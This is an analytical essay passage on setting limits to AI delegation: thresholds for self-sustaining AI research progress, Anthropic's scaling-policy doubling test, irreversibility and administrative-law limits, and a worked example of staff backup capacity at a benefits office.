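Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated when this loop would make progress *self-sustaining*. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Their condition is

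r × e × k > 1

Here r is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, e is how strongly research effort responds when AI becomes more capable, and k is how strongly AI's capability responds when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and on this index k is about 6.5. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

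The actual gain appears to be smaller. In early 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Since then, Anthropic's best models have gained 16 points, and in a company survey its engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

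The estimate of 9 per cent could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their gains, and engineering is only part of research. But the estimate is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and another that it grows only 2.5-fold a year for large models. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The table shows the formula's results for different growth rates. The last row is hypothetical.

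| Annual growth of algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth of research effort | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Threefold | 15% |
| Tenfold | Threefold | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | Threefold | 18% |
| Threefold | Fivefold | 23% |

If these results formed the zone of uncertainty, the boundary scientists' rule would put the limit at 7 per cent. The estimated gain of 9 per cent would already exceed it, although Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet. As with the planetary boundaries, a cautious limit can be crossed well before the threshold. But this range comes from a few rough estimates and a model whose creators say it may be wrong.

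The threshold also does not correspond to any particular share of research done by AI. If better algorithms become harder to find, progress could slow even after companies have delegated all their research. Progress could also accelerate while people still do some of the work. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could weaken the loop at any stage.

Crossing the threshold would not be harmful in itself, and faster progress could bring benefits as well as dangers. Cunningham and colleagues worry that laws, labour markets and safeguards would have less time to adjust, and that one company or government could gain far more power than the rest.

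### Limits that already exist

Anthropic has used a limit based on the past pace of AI progress. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a test of whether AI had made two years' worth of progress in one. The company measured progress by effective computing power, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year on average from early 2018 to early 2024. Two years' worth of progress in one year would therefore mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

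The choice of reference pace could decide whether the limit has been crossed, as the choice of baseline did for ocean acidification. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that computing power for training grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, which together give 12- to 15-fold growth. Doubling this slower pace would mean growth of 144- to 225-fold in a year. If effective computing power grew 500-fold in a year, the pace would have more than doubled by these estimates but not by Anthropic's. The estimates cover different years and kinds of progress, so they do not show that Anthropic's figure is wrong.

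Anthropic's reference period is also only a baseline for measuring speed. Nobody has shown that the pace of 2018 to 2024 was safe or that twice that pace is dangerous, so the factor of two is a convention, like the factor of ten in the extinction limit.

Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that progress is probably not self-sustaining, but we can't tell from this whether its pace has doubled. Companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips, without any help from AI researchers.

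A limit also needs a consequence, because a company can keep measuring against it after giving up a promise to stop there. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

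Limits based on irreversibility, like the one Shu and Wei propose, don't need a baseline from the past. But whether a decision can be reversed depends partly on institutions. Shu and Wei count large financial sales as irreversible, yet exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash. A country could safely delegate more by making more decisions reversible, such as by adding waiting periods and appeals.

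Shu and Wei also present a proof that their limits would keep ultimate control with people. The proof assumes the hardest part, which is that institutions enforce the limits. Shu and Wei expect organisations to erode such limits over time because human review is slow and expensive.

Administrative law restricts how people delegate. Caputo notes that American courts expect Congress to be especially explicit when it hands an agency a question of major importance. A similar rule could require a legislature to vote before an AI system took over decisions such as prison sentencing. Caputo suggests that when a company sets its own risk thresholds, AI could do the research and propose a figure, while an accountable person decides whether to accept it.

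Courts can enforce such procedures without measuring how much a society has delegated. But the procedures set no ceiling, so many properly authorised delegations could still add up to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The law also changes, as it did in 2024 when the US Supreme Court ended American courts' 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

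| Limit | What it restricts | Past baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's doubling test | Pace of AI progress | 2018 to 2024 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| Trading pauses | Speed of price changes | Recent prices | They act only once trouble has begun |
| Irreversibility | Kinds of decision | None | People may disagree about what is reversible |
| Administrative law | How people authorise and review delegation | None | No ceiling on the total |

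### A limit for an imaginary office

An invented example shows how people could set a limit on delegation without a reference period. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to decide 10,000 cases a day, and its managers will tolerate a backlog of up to 20,000. If the AI fails for d days and the staff can decide c cases a day without it, the backlog at the end is

d × (10,000 − c)

To keep the backlog within 20,000, the staff must be able to handle

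c ≥ 10,000 − 20,000/d

If outages last between 5 and 10 days, the required capacity is between 6,000 and 8,000 cases a day. This range is the zone of uncertainty. Staff capacity, like forest cover, should stay high, so the cautious limit is the upper end, 8,000.

The managers need to know the daily workload and the likely length of an outage, but not how many cases people decided in 2010 or any other year. They also have to decide how long applicants can wait, which is a value judgement. Someone who needs the money for rent may be unable to wait even two days. If the managers halved the tolerated backlog, the limit would rise to 9,000.

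The limit also depends on which outages the managers consider. A 30-day outage would require a capacity of about 9,300. If the managers leave out such an outage as too unlikely, they accept a risk not included in the figure of 8,000, and the carbon dioxide boundary has the same weakness.

The limit so far is on staff capacity, so AI could decide every case as long as the staff were able to take over. But staff may need practice to keep that ability. Suppose the office has 200 staff who can each decide 40 cases a day, and each must decide at least 15 a day without AI to keep up their skills. Together they need 3,000 cases a day, so AI can decide at most 70 per cent of the total.

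The minimum of 15 is the hardest figure to estimate and would require studies like those of colonoscopy. If the managers set it too low and the staff became a fifth slower, the staff could decide only 6,400 cases a day. A ten-day outage would then leave 36,000 people waiting, almost twice the tolerated number.

### How far the method transfers

The office example supports using the boundary scientists' method. When capacity falls below 8,000, waits after an outage get longer, but nothing collapses. The limits for forests and nitrogen likewise work without a global threshold. An office may find it easier to set a reasoned convention than Earth system scientists do, because it can run drills, compare itself with other offices and correct its mistakes.

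One argument against the transfer is that institutions adapt. Governments cannot choose the temperature at which an ice sheet melts, but an office can hire more staff or buy a second AI system. Exchanges and regulators changed the rules of trading after the flash crash, and the Norwegian trial suggests that doctors may recover lost skills fairly quickly. A limit that makes sense today could be needlessly strict in a few years.

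Adaptation can also make an institution less safe. After three years without an outage, managers will be tempted to cut staff who seem to have little to do, and the office will be least prepared when the AI fails. This is a reason to review the limit at fixed intervals instead of relaxing it whenever things are going well.

Disagreement about aims is a more serious problem. Even in colonoscopy, where everyone wants doctors to find growths, the value of unaided skill is unclear. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose AI worked on 99 days out of 100 and detection without it fell by 6 points. The average gain would still be about 8 points:

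0.99 × 8.1 − 0.01 × 6 = 7.96

A rule that kept AI switched off on many more days to protect unaided skill would then leave more growths undetected than it saved.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect, however, that such trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because regular exposure to it may have made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. In their data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. A baseline from before AI therefore helps measure its effect, even if it does not determine the limit.

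In other fields, such as bail decisions, people disagree about what the work is for. More data on error rates would not resolve that disagreement.

A global total would also hide the differences between institutions. Delegation, like water consumption, mostly adds up from local use. A hospital that maintains its doctors' skills does not make an army's automated weapons safer, and a world total could stay the same while delegation moved from film recommendations to air strikes. Each institution needs its own limit, such as a minimum detection rate for a hospital's doctors working without AI, or a ban on delegating certain decisions in an army.

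AI research is closer to a systemic process. If one company's AI began to accelerate its own improvement, the effects could reach people everywhere, as those of carbon dioxide emissions do. The case for a worldwide limit is strongest here, but the data are poor. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They want companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI, which would help outsiders judge how close progress is to becoming self-sustaining.
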